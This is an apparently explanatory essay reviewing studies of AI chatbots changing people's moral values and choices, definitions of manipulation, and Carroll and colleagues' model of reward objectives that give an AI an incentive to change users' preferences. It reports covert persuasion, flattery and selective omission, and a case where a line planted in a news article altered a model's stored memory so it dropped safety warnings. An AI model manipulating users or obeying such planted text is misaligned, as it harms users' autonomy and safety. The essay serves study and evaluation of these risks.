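Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that concealed its purpose. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds, it tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

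Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Only 26 people had also discussed an act that the chatbot tried to make them judge more harshly, and their average rating of such acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

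Teng and colleagues describe these effects as large and say that they grew over the two weeks, but their statistics don't support this. They report a *d* of 2.27 for the final rise among the 26, which would imply a *p*-value far smaller than the 0.008 they give. When they compare the persuasive and neutral chats directly, they report much lower values, 0.181 just after the chat and 0.413 two weeks later, but these don't match their test results either. A standard measure of the effect in this kind of comparison is the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. By this measure, the effect shrank from 0.49 (3.514/√51) just after the chat to 0.31 (2.081/√45) two weeks later.

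The comparison with neutral chats has another weakness. Someone who gives an unusually high rating tends to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, so this tendency looks like persuasion. The researchers counted a fall from 7 to 6 as a success for the persuasive chatbot, but after a neutral chat they counted it as a negative change, which rises in other ratings could cancel out.

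Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low initial ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither changed noticeably within the session, so the chatbot's immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell after neutral chats too, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two also narrowed, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain.

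Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. From this, the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have tested this better.

### Why only some of the changes lasted

| Study | Did the AI argue for a side? | Comparison | What the researchers measured | How long the change lasted |
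|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Reading a fixed AI text | General values, with new questions each time | Gone by the next task |
| Lyu and colleagues, study 1 | Yes, for one moral theory | A chatbot arguing for the other theory | Verdicts on the same 20 dilemmas each time | At least two weeks, with some decline |
| Lyu and colleagues, study 2 | Yes, for one moral theory | No AI | Verdicts on 20 dilemmas and views on 11 policies | Measured only in the same session |
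| Teng and colleagues | Yes, without saying so | A chat about something unrelated | Ratings of the same eight acts each time | Two weeks, but of uncertain size |

Arguing for a side may make a change last, but the studies also differ in what they asked people later. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions, so participants had no earlier answers to repeat. The other two teams asked again about the dilemmas or acts that people had discussed with the chatbot. Someone who remembers deciding that the manager's favouritism was understandable may give the same answer two weeks later without having changed their general standards.

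Lyu and colleagues' participants also talked with AI more. They discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that took the same approach every time, while Rahman and colleagues' participants discussed one dilemma. Twenty balanced conversations might have had a more lasting effect than one.

Teng and colleagues suggest that chatbots have lasting effects because they can tailor arguments to each person. None of the three teams tested tailoring separately. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people were at first less inclined to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one.

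### What the answers cannot show

All three teams relied on what people said about themselves, imaginary cases or how they would vote. Participants may guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk seems greatest in Lyu and colleagues' studies, where participants gave their verdict straight after a chatbot argued for a moral theory. The researchers see the change that remained after two weeks as a sign that people had accepted the arguments. But people also like to be consistent, so they may have repeated answers they first gave to be agreeable. Teng and colleagues took the useful precaution of having participants talk to the chatbot in Chinese, which the participants knew the experimenter couldn't understand.

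Priming is another possible explanation. Recently used ideas come to mind more easily and, for a while, affect how people interpret what comes next. Rahman and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. Priming accounts well for a change that disappears by the next task, but less well for one that remains after two weeks.

Changed moral verdicts may also reflect changed beliefs. Teng and colleagues told the chatbot to bring up factors such as pressure on the wrongdoer and whether the harm was reversible. A participant who came to believe that the manager had acted under pressure could change her verdict without changing her moral standards. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their dilemmas assume that the harmful act will certainly produce the promised benefit, but a participant may reject the act because she doubts that it will. If a chatbot caused that doubt, her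 deontological score could rise even if she cared no more about moral rules than before.

None of the researchers observed how participants behaved in their daily lives, or followed them for more than about two weeks after the chats. The experiments show that conversations with AI can change reported priorities and moral judgments, but they can't establish lasting changes in anyone's values.

### Separating information, argument and conversation

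Researchers could separate the possible causes by varying one at a time. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They gave three chatbots the same accurate facts about US defence spending. One chatbot was neutral, one favoured lower spending and one favoured higher spending, with the last two framing the facts through values such as pacifism or fiscal responsibility. The 336 participants tended to move in the direction their chatbot favoured, which the facts alone can't explain. But over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending came to hold their original position more firmly. Wise and colleagues call their study exploratory. They excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, and many of those excluded may have stopped because they disliked the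 conversation.

A fuller experiment would also separate conversation from reading. Researchers could give each reader the transcript of someone else's chat about the same dilemma. Readers and chatters would then see the same information and arguments, but only the chatters would have asked the questions. With everyone spending the same amount of time on the task, five groups would be enough:

| Group | Receives new considerations | Meets arguments for one side | Asks own questions |
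|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks and writes alone | No | No | No |
| Reads a balanced chat | Yes | No | No |
| Has a balanced chat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads a one-sided chat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a one-sided chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference between reading a balanced chat and thinking alone would show the effect of information. Comparing one-sided with balanced transcripts would show what argument adds, and comparing chatters with readers would show what conversation adds. The researchers could also test whether argument works better in conversation:

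(one-sided chat − one-sided reading) − (balanced chat − balanced reading)

If arguing for a side added 0.1 points among readers and 0.3 among people who chatted, this figure would be 0.2. It is harder to estimate than a simple difference because it combines the errors in four averages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a simple difference of *d* = 0.4, researchers need about 100 people in each group. To detect a figure of the same size here, they need about 200 in each group, or 1,000 across the five groups. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, although measuring everyone's values beforehand would reduce the number needed.

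Another research team could limit demand effects by asking about participants' values in what looks like an unrelated survey, some days before the chat and again a day, a month and six months after it. The later surveys should use new questions and dilemmas so that participants can't repeat remembered answers. They should also ask what participants believe about each case, to show whether participants changed their verdicts because their beliefs changed. Choices that require giving up time or money would provide evidence beyond what participants say.

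If the groups differed at first but were alike after six months, that would support the view that information leaves values unchanged. Lasting differences on unfamiliar questions, even among people who had only read a balanced chat, would count strongly against that view, unless changed beliefs explained them.

Testing the view about initiative would require another step. Researchers can't assign people to take the initiative, but they could randomly offer half of each group a chance to act on what they had discussed, such as a month's trial of volunteering. If values changed lastingly only among people who received the offer, and mainly among those who accepted it, that would suggest that conversation can start a change of values but people have to carry it through themselves.

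## How informing differs from manipulating

Lyu et al. and Teng et al. gave their chatbots a side to argue, so we can easily see how those chatbots could steer people. Steering is harder to identify when an assistant's statements are all true and it has no declared side. Mira's assistant still has to select which facts about the jobs to mention and in what order, and either could change her choice.

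### True statements that steer

Suppose the jobs also differ in security, where job A scores 9 and job B scores 3. For independence, A still scores 2 and B scores 9. Mira hasn't thought about either feature. If she gives each newly mentioned feature a weight of 0.2 and splits the remaining weight equally between pay and free time, her choice depends on which features the assistant mentions.

| New feature the assistant mentions | Job A | Job B | Her choice |
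|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.2 | 6.2 | B |
| Security | 6.6 | 5.0 | A |
| Both | 5.8 | 5.7 | A, narrowly |

An assistant comparing jobs for a user has to select what to mention, because jobs differ in dozens of ways and people stop reading. Even a complete list has to put something first. A workable definition of manipulation therefore can't count selection alone as manipulation.

The order in which people read information made a clear difference in a shopping experiment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers rewrote Amazon's summaries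 so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features.

According to the researchers' model, a summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.4 points when people read it after the reviews and about 0.9 points when they read it before them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, especially when they came first, although people who had just read a seller's description may have had more room to move down than up.

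These figures measure the change right after each source, so they don't show that an early summary has a lasting effect. When the two sources conflicted, the reviews influenced people more than the summary did. Order probably matters most for people who read the summary and stop there. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

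Omissions are harder to notice than the order of information, because nothing on the screen shows what is missing. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five AI models on 100 everyday decisions, varying only the note each model had stored about the user. Each decision had two or three critical items, meaning facts that could change the decision or protect the user. Without a note about the user's style, 4 to 16 per cent of answers left out a critical item, depending on the model. With a note that the user prefers short, simple answers, 12 to 64 per cent did. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

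The note can also come from someone other than the user. In one version, the user asked the model to summarise a news article that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro stored the line every time as the user's wish for very short answers without warnings. After that, 93 per cent of Gemini's answers and 84 per cent of DeepSeek's missed a critical item. When a user with an attached garage asked where to run a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and did not warn about carbon monoxide. The same line had no detectable effect on answers from GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

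Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, as Mira's does. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After the planted line, DeepSeek picked one without explaining the trade-off in 95 per cent of answers, and Gemini in 80 per cent. Cahyono counted an item as missing only if two AI judges agreed. An AI model wrote the answer key, and one person reviewed it. No users took part, so the study did not test how these answers would affect people's decisions.

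### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Influence is hidden when the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily notice it even if they tried. On the paper's fuller account, manipulators also act intentionally and usually exploit a weakness in the person's judgement.

This definition works well if an employer secretly pays for Mira's assistant to praise independence and leave out security. But if influence only had to be hidden to count as manipulation, almost every short answer would qualify, because Mira can't easily find out why an honest assistant mentioned five features out of forty. Requiring intent and exploitation as well excludes most of these innocent cases.

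But the definition also excludes influence that nobody hides. Suppose the assistant openly pushes Mira to take job B by telling her every morning that she would be letting her father down if she didn't. This might well wear her down, even though she knows exactly what the assistant is doing.

It can also be unclear which part of an influence has to be hidden for it to count as manipulation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with stock-market experience to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose companies for which any ranking was defensible. They also decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, whatever the participant thought, and the AI presented that ranking as its own judgement.

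For half the participants, the AI related its arguments to details such as their job, income, household and values. For half the participants, chosen independently of the first half, it matched its writing style to their personality. It used the same facts about the companies throughout.

| Measure | Without arguments tailored to circumstances | With tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
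| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (4 is the maximum) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt that the AI tailored its advice to them (1 to 7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt that the AI influenced them (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Judged the AI's ranking to be right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Tailoring the AI's arguments reliably affected participants' rankings, but matching its style did not. Participants noticed both the tailoring and its influence, but they didn't rate the AI as noticeably more or less trustworthy, intelligent or correct. However, tailoring made no detectable difference to how likely participants said they were to invest in each company, and nobody had money at stake.

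This influence was partly hidden. Participants could see that the AI was using facts about their lives, but they didn't know that someone else had chosen its conclusion. Similarly, a career assistant could openly relate job B to Mira's age and rent while concealing that an employer had paid it to recommend B. That assistant counts as manipulative only if the definition covers the hidden purpose of the influence as well as its method.

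### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger, 2023) finds no agreed definition of manipulation in the literature and describes the possible definitions along four axes. Judging Mira's assistant by any one axis alone gives the wrong answer in some cases.

| Axis | Question about the assistant | Worrying case it can miss | Innocent case it can catch |
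|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing Mira raise its score in training? | It follows a line planted on a web page and omits security | It describes both jobs fairly, although its training rewards pleasing users |
| Intent | Does it act as if it were trying to change her? | Habitual flattery strengthens whatever she says first | It sets out to change her mind by correcting her mistake about job B's holidays |
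| Covertness | Is she unaware of how it influences her? | It openly puts pressure on her every day | It lists jobs by start date, and she doesn't notice |
| Harm | Does the influence leave her worse off? | It secretly steers her to a job that happens to suit her | It informs her fairly, and the employer she picks goes bankrupt |

Carroll and his co-authors propose that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The phrase "as if" lets them apply the definition without deciding whether a machine really has intentions. Their definition doesn't require harm, which seems right, since an assistant that secretly steers a user into a suitable job has still taken part of the decision away from them.

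A definition that combines the conditions correctly excludes the innocent assistants in the first three rows. The assistant that corrects Mira's mistake acts intentionally but openly, and the one that sorts by start date isn't trying to change her. But the definition also misses every case that lacks one of the required features, including the flattery, the open pressure and the planted line. Missing the planted line is perhaps the least troubling, because the person who planted it is a manipulator by any standard and the assistant is the tool. Still, Mira is no better informed, and an evaluator who tested only the assistant's own aims would find nothing wrong.

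### Learning what users like or teaching them to like it

Suppose a job site trains Mira's assistant to get her to open more of the jobs it suggests, and after a month she opens twice as many. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, point out that a record like this is hard to interpret when a system keeps learning from its users and acting on them. The system may have learned what she likes, she may have learned or changed on her own, or the system may have taught her to behave in the way that raises its score.

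Their account focuses on what happens over weeks of use, which checking any single answer would miss. Each suggestion could be accurate and reasonable even if together they gradually narrowed what Mira looked for.

Testing for manipulation by looking for changed preferences can also lead to errors. The test can miss an assistant that lies about job B's pension, because Mira would then choose B by the standards she already had. It can also wrongly flag an assistant whose suggestions led her to discover that she enjoys working alone. That assistant changed what she wanted, and its score rose as a result, but she may be grateful. To distinguish this case from manipulation, an evaluator needs to know how the change happened and what Mira thinks of it.

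### Whether the user would approve

One test is to show Mira everything the assistant did and ask whether she approves. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), where he argued that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Colburn's test is narrower because it depends only on whether an influence could still explain a person's preference once she knew about the influence.

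This test has few problems with selection. Mira would probably not mind learning that the assistant had cut forty features to five to save her time, but she would object if an employer had paid for that selection. She would probably also object to the daily messages about her father, which the hiddenness test does not count as manipulation.

But people sometimes resent fair answers. Mira might be angry that the assistant reminded her she had left two earlier jobs because of long hours, even though the reminder was true and relevant. She might also approve for bad reasons. If the assistant has spent months encouraging her to trust it over her own judgement, that encouragement may be why she approves. Christman guards against this by requiring that the influence hasn't impaired the person's ability to reflect. An evaluator could instead ask what Mira would have said before she started using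 the assistant, but that would rule out any change she would have rejected then, even one she may later be glad of. Ammann's test of self-determination, whether she could have stopped or redirected the process, is easier to apply but doesn't help with influence she never noticed.

In practice, people often approve of exchanges that look worrying to an outsider. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. One of the ratings was for the potential for value-judgement distortion, which arises when users leave moral judgements to the AI, so its values could displace their own. The classifiers rated this potential as severe when users did this systematically, and lowest when the AI helped users clarify their own values and offered several perspectives.

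Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases. In many of the moderate and severe cases, the AI judged someone in the user's life. It might call a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and tell the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgements and rarely objected to them.

The researchers also looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when the transcript suggested that a user had actually made a value judgement that wasn't their own. These low ratings are not surprising, because the classifiers identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. The researchers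 found no such cases in the December conversations, perhaps because people who regret taking an AI's advice seldom return to the conversation to say so.

A thumbs-up is weak evidence of endorsement in Christman's sense, since the person who gave it liked the conversation without knowing how the AI arrived at its replies. It could still affect how developers train their systems. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement or decisions. Choosing the best-scoring of up to 32 replies did little to change how often the AI did this.

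### Whether disclosure helps

Telling users how they are being influenced should help if the problem is that the influence is hidden, but the evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues, who ran the stock experiment, review studies in which researchers told people that an AI had written a message, that it had tailored the message to their personality, or that a writing assistant was biased. None of these disclosures removed the influence. Participants in the stock experiment recognised the tailoring without being told and still changed their rankings more.

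People who doubt an AI's advice can also be swayed by it. Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI judged its advice less correct than others did, but moved further towards it. This is partly because they started further away, and as a share of that distance they moved about as much as the others. In the shopping experiment, participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6 per cent of cases, but the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent.

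More detailed disclosure worked much better in an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They recruited 488 US adults to seek advice from an AI agent that was secretly trying to persuade them of something harmful, such as taking greater risks with their money. Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. For 250 of them it was an ordinary chat. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which worked in stages:

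- After the agent's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used.
- A small tag then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure.
- Clicking on a reply highlighted the phrase in question, explained how it might work on the reader and named the hidden aim it might serve.
- A summary showed how often the agent had used each kind of pressure so far.

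People who used DISARM shifted 78 per cent less towards the agent's aim than those who didn't. They also judged the agent less ethical and less reliable, whereas participants in the stock experiment rated the AI much the same whether or not it tailored its arguments. DISARM may have worked better than simple labels because it told people the agent's aim and showed them its methods. The experiment had no group that saw only a simple label, so it can't confirm this.

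The study also can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad. Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the warnings may have made people distrust whatever they read. Testing this would require having some participants talk to an honest adviser that the warnings occasionally flag by mistake.

DISARM also had information that would rarely be available in practice. The agent planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read the plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately. An AI classifier's labels matched theirs little more than chance would predict. If trained readers can't agree on which sentences are manipulative, Mira is unlikely to spot them while choosing a job.

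An interface that highlights suspicious phrases also cannot flag an omission. Cahyono told models not to leave out anything that could change the user's decision, and to say so if they had shortened an answer. In this test, the models had a stored note that the user was anxious and preferred short answers, and the user also asked them to keep it simple. The share of Gemini's answers with an unacknowledged gap fell from 54 to 5 per cent, but the share that missed a critical item fell only from 68 to 58 per cent, so Gemini was mostly acknowledging gaps without filling them. Having the model first list what the user must know, without seeing the notes about her, restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. Telling Mira that some things were left out would usefully prompt her to ask more, but a sentence about job security would help her more.

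### What evaluators can measure

Evaluators can test most of the disputed features separately, so they don't have to agree on a definition of manipulation first. People who define it differently can then use the results that fit their definition.

| What to measure | How to measure it for a career assistant | Whose definition needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Randomly assign which job the assistant favours, and compare users' choices | Everyone's |
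| Omission | Check answers against a list of facts that could change the decision, and note whether the assistant admits to gaps | Those who stress hiddenness |
| Aim | Tell the assistant that the job it favours is no longer available, and see whether it describes the other jobs differently | Those who stress intent |
| Awareness | Ask users what they think the assistant was trying to do, before telling them | Those who stress covertness |
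| Approval | Show users what the assistant did and why, and let them choose again | Those who stress endorsement |
| Outcome | Ask users months later how the job turned out and whether they regret the choice | Those who stress harm |

Satisfaction ratings can't replace any of these. In the stock experiment, tailoring changed people's rankings but barely affected their ratings of the AI, so Rahman and colleagues recommend that evaluators report changes in decisions alongside what users say about the system.

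With random assignment, the evaluator also doesn't need to decide what a neutral answer would be. Suppose 60 per cent of users choose job B when the assistant favours B, and 35 per cent choose it when the assistant favours A. Because users were assigned at random, the evaluator can attribute the 25-percentage-point gap to the side the assistant took, allowing for sampling error. Both versions should have access to the same facts, so that the gap reflects how the assistant selected and presented them.

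The evaluator could then tell everyone which job the assistant had been set to favour, and let them choose again. If the gap shrank to 5 points, most of the steering had depended on users not knowing. If it stayed at 25, users might have found the arguments good on their merits, or the disclosure might have come too late to undo their effect. To help separate these explanations, the evaluator could tell another group before the conversation. A small gap in that group would make late disclosure the more likely explanation.

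## What happens to value learning when the AI changes the preferences it learns

Training an assistant on users' ratings can reward it for getting users to want what it already offers, even if nobody tells it to argue for a position. Value learning usually assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption and work out which behaviour the same training methods would then reward.

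### A model of a person who can change

Engineers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person to this model. It has five parts:

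- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
- *Θ* is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′.
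- *R*(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward function of a person in state θ. There is one for each cognitive state.

The AI's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can evaluate what happens to them in another. Mira can say today how she would want an assistant to treat her next year, even if she will want something else by then. The same step may therefore get different scores depending on which state the person evaluates it from, and the designer has to choose which score counts.

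Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if

P(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … | always do nothing).

An AI influences a person if the person's cognitive states are likely to follow a different course than they would have without the AI. If Mira would have grown keener on free time at the same rate without the assistant, it hasn't influenced her. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

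This definition doesn't depend on the system's intent, so it includes side effects that intent-based definitions of manipulation leave out. Applying it requires knowing what "doing nothing" means, which can be unclear when, for example, a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

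In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back. His ratings depend on whether he is currently a conspiracy theorist.

| Who is rating | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

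Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even when he would believe them, whereas Influenced Bob wants to see them even when he would have stopped believing them.

There are at least three ways to add up these ratings. Let θ₁ be Bob's state when the AI chooses its first action, a₁, and let θ₄ be his state after the AI's third action.

| Objective | Who rates each step | Total over three steps |
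|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃) |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₁) + R(a₃; θ₁) |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | R(a₁; θ₄) + R(a₂; θ₄) + R(a₃; θ₄) |

The next table gives the totals for an AI that never shows conspiracy theories, then for one that always does. Bob starts in his natural state in every column except the fourth. No plan that mixes the two actions has a higher total than the better of these two.

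| Horizon | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Initial reward, if Bob starts out influenced | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 or −100 | 10 or −100 | −100 or 100 | 10 or 100 |
| 2 steps | 20 or 0 | 20 or −200 | −200 or 200 | 20 or 200 |
| 3 steps | 30 or 100 | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | 30 or 300 |

### Real-time reward can favour changing the person

Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 points because natural Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 because influenced Bob loves it. Over *H* steps, constant influence scores 100*H* − 200 points in total, while leaving him alone scores 10*H*, so influence is the better plan when *H* is at least 3.

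Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective. Their reward is usually clicks or other engagement, and users click on whatever appeals to them at that moment.

Adding up Bob's ratings assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth ten times as much as 10 points from natural Bob, so the higher total doesn't by itself show that he is better off. Villiger raised a similar problem about comparing one parent's scores with another's.

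Another of the paper's examples shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose natural Bob gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while influenced Bob gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both would rather be left alone. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10 points, while influencing him once and then leaving him alone earns 25. The system would therefore change Bob against the wishes of both versions of him, only because the changed version gives more points to everything. Someone who thinks the points measure happiness might still approve, but Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement that both versions share.

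The model could use one reward function instead of several if Bob's cognitive state were treated as part of the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural way to do this is to score each step by the cognitive state Bob is in at the time, which is equivalent to real-time reward. With any other way, the designer must still choose between Bobs.

### Longer horizons

Influence often reduces reward at first and increases it later, so a longer horizon can make it worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. A particular action, in a state the AI can reach, permanently switches the person to the second. Nothing in these cases happens by chance.

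Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The theorem says that real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

where ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the state just after the switch. The maximum covers every policy π₀ that never makes the switch. In words, if the person would on average give higher ratings after changing than they ever could without changing, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

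The proof works because reaching the switch takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, any loss during those steps has less and less effect on the average, shrinking towards zero, while the gain of more than ε per step keeps accumulating.

Constant influence can earn more in total even when the gain per step is tiny. Suppose influenced Bob gave conspiracy theories 11 points instead of 100, only one more than natural Bob gives for being left alone. Constant influence would then earn 11*H* − 111 points over *H* steps, which is more than 10*H* once *H* reaches 112. A system that interacts with someone several times a day would reach 112 steps within weeks. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same.

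Short horizons aren't reliably safe either. A system that considers only the next click may show clickbait, although clickbait makes users think less of its recommendations and click less later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. But a system with a longer horizon could also learn that making people addicted increases its reward, which a system planning one click ahead can't learn. In another constructed example, influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

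It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

### Initial reward can lock people in

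Scoring everything by Bob's original ratings seems to avoid these problems, because the system gains nothing from making him easier to please. If Bob starts out natural, the best plan is to leave him alone.

Suppose a user already believes conspiracy theories, and the system scores every step by the ratings he gave at the start. Its best plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance one day, the system would draw him back in, an effect called lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every few months won't prevent this if the system has kept him a believer, because he will still ask for more.

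Carroll and colleagues suggest that some forms of reward modelling resemble this objective, because developers first learn what people want and then train a system to pursue it. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward model from a user, Charlie, while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

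In a more detailed example, a person and a robot make soup together in a cooking game. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ points for every onion they deliver and 1 − θ for every plate, so θ measures how much they like handling onions. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

A player who starts with θ = 0 enjoys only plates. If they did all the deliveries, they would get 26 points per soup, but someone with θ = 1 would get 28. A robot maximising real-time reward could therefore block the plates until the player gave up and learned to like onions. A robot maximising initial reward would instead have a reason to stop a player who was about to try onions, since a single delivery would raise θ to ½. The player would then want to spend more time on onions, which are worth nothing by their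 original ratings.

Nobody ran this game as an experiment, but it illustrates how lock-in can hold back someone who is trying to change. In Callard's terms, the player who picks up an onion out of curiosity may be starting to aspire to something. A system that acted on their old preferences would stop them before they found out whether they liked it.

### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man they call Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

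By Derek's initial ratings, the best plan is to get him writing poetry and keep him at it. The assistant gains nothing from changing his mind about poetry, but living as a poet puts him off it. Once he is a poet, he rates each further step at −10, so a hundred steps total −1,000 by his current ratings, even though the objective counts them as a success.

Measuring Derek's preferences again at every step would help, because the assistant would stop encouraging him as soon as he hated the life. It wouldn't help Bob, because he likes what he has become.

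The assistant doesn't obviously wrong Derek by getting him started. He knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, much as Voorhoeve's artist wanted to stay an artist. The case for stopping is much stronger once he wants to give up but the assistant carries on.

### Final reward licenses persuasion

Under final reward, Bob's earlier objections don't matter if he approves by the end. At a horizon of one step, showing him a single conspiracy theory earns 100 points because the influenced Bob approves of it in retrospect, while doing nothing earns 10. Influence is therefore optimal at a shorter horizon than under real-time reward.

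It has a sensible motive, since people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. A student who resented a demanding teacher may be grateful by the end of the course, but a cult member may also be grateful for having been indoctrinated.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with RLHF, in which a rater usually reads a whole response before judging it. By then, the response may already have influenced the rater. Training can therefore reward flattery, an air of authority or leaving out inconvenient facts. The rater is often a paid annotator rather than the eventual user, in which case the direct incentive is to win over the annotator, though habits that work on annotators may also work on Mira.

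These comparisons between objectives and real methods are loose. They depend on assumptions, including that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes and that everyone's cognitive state changes by the same rules. When those assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of different people at different times. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to create influence incentives too, but it is harder to predict which ones.

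### The same numbers with a different story

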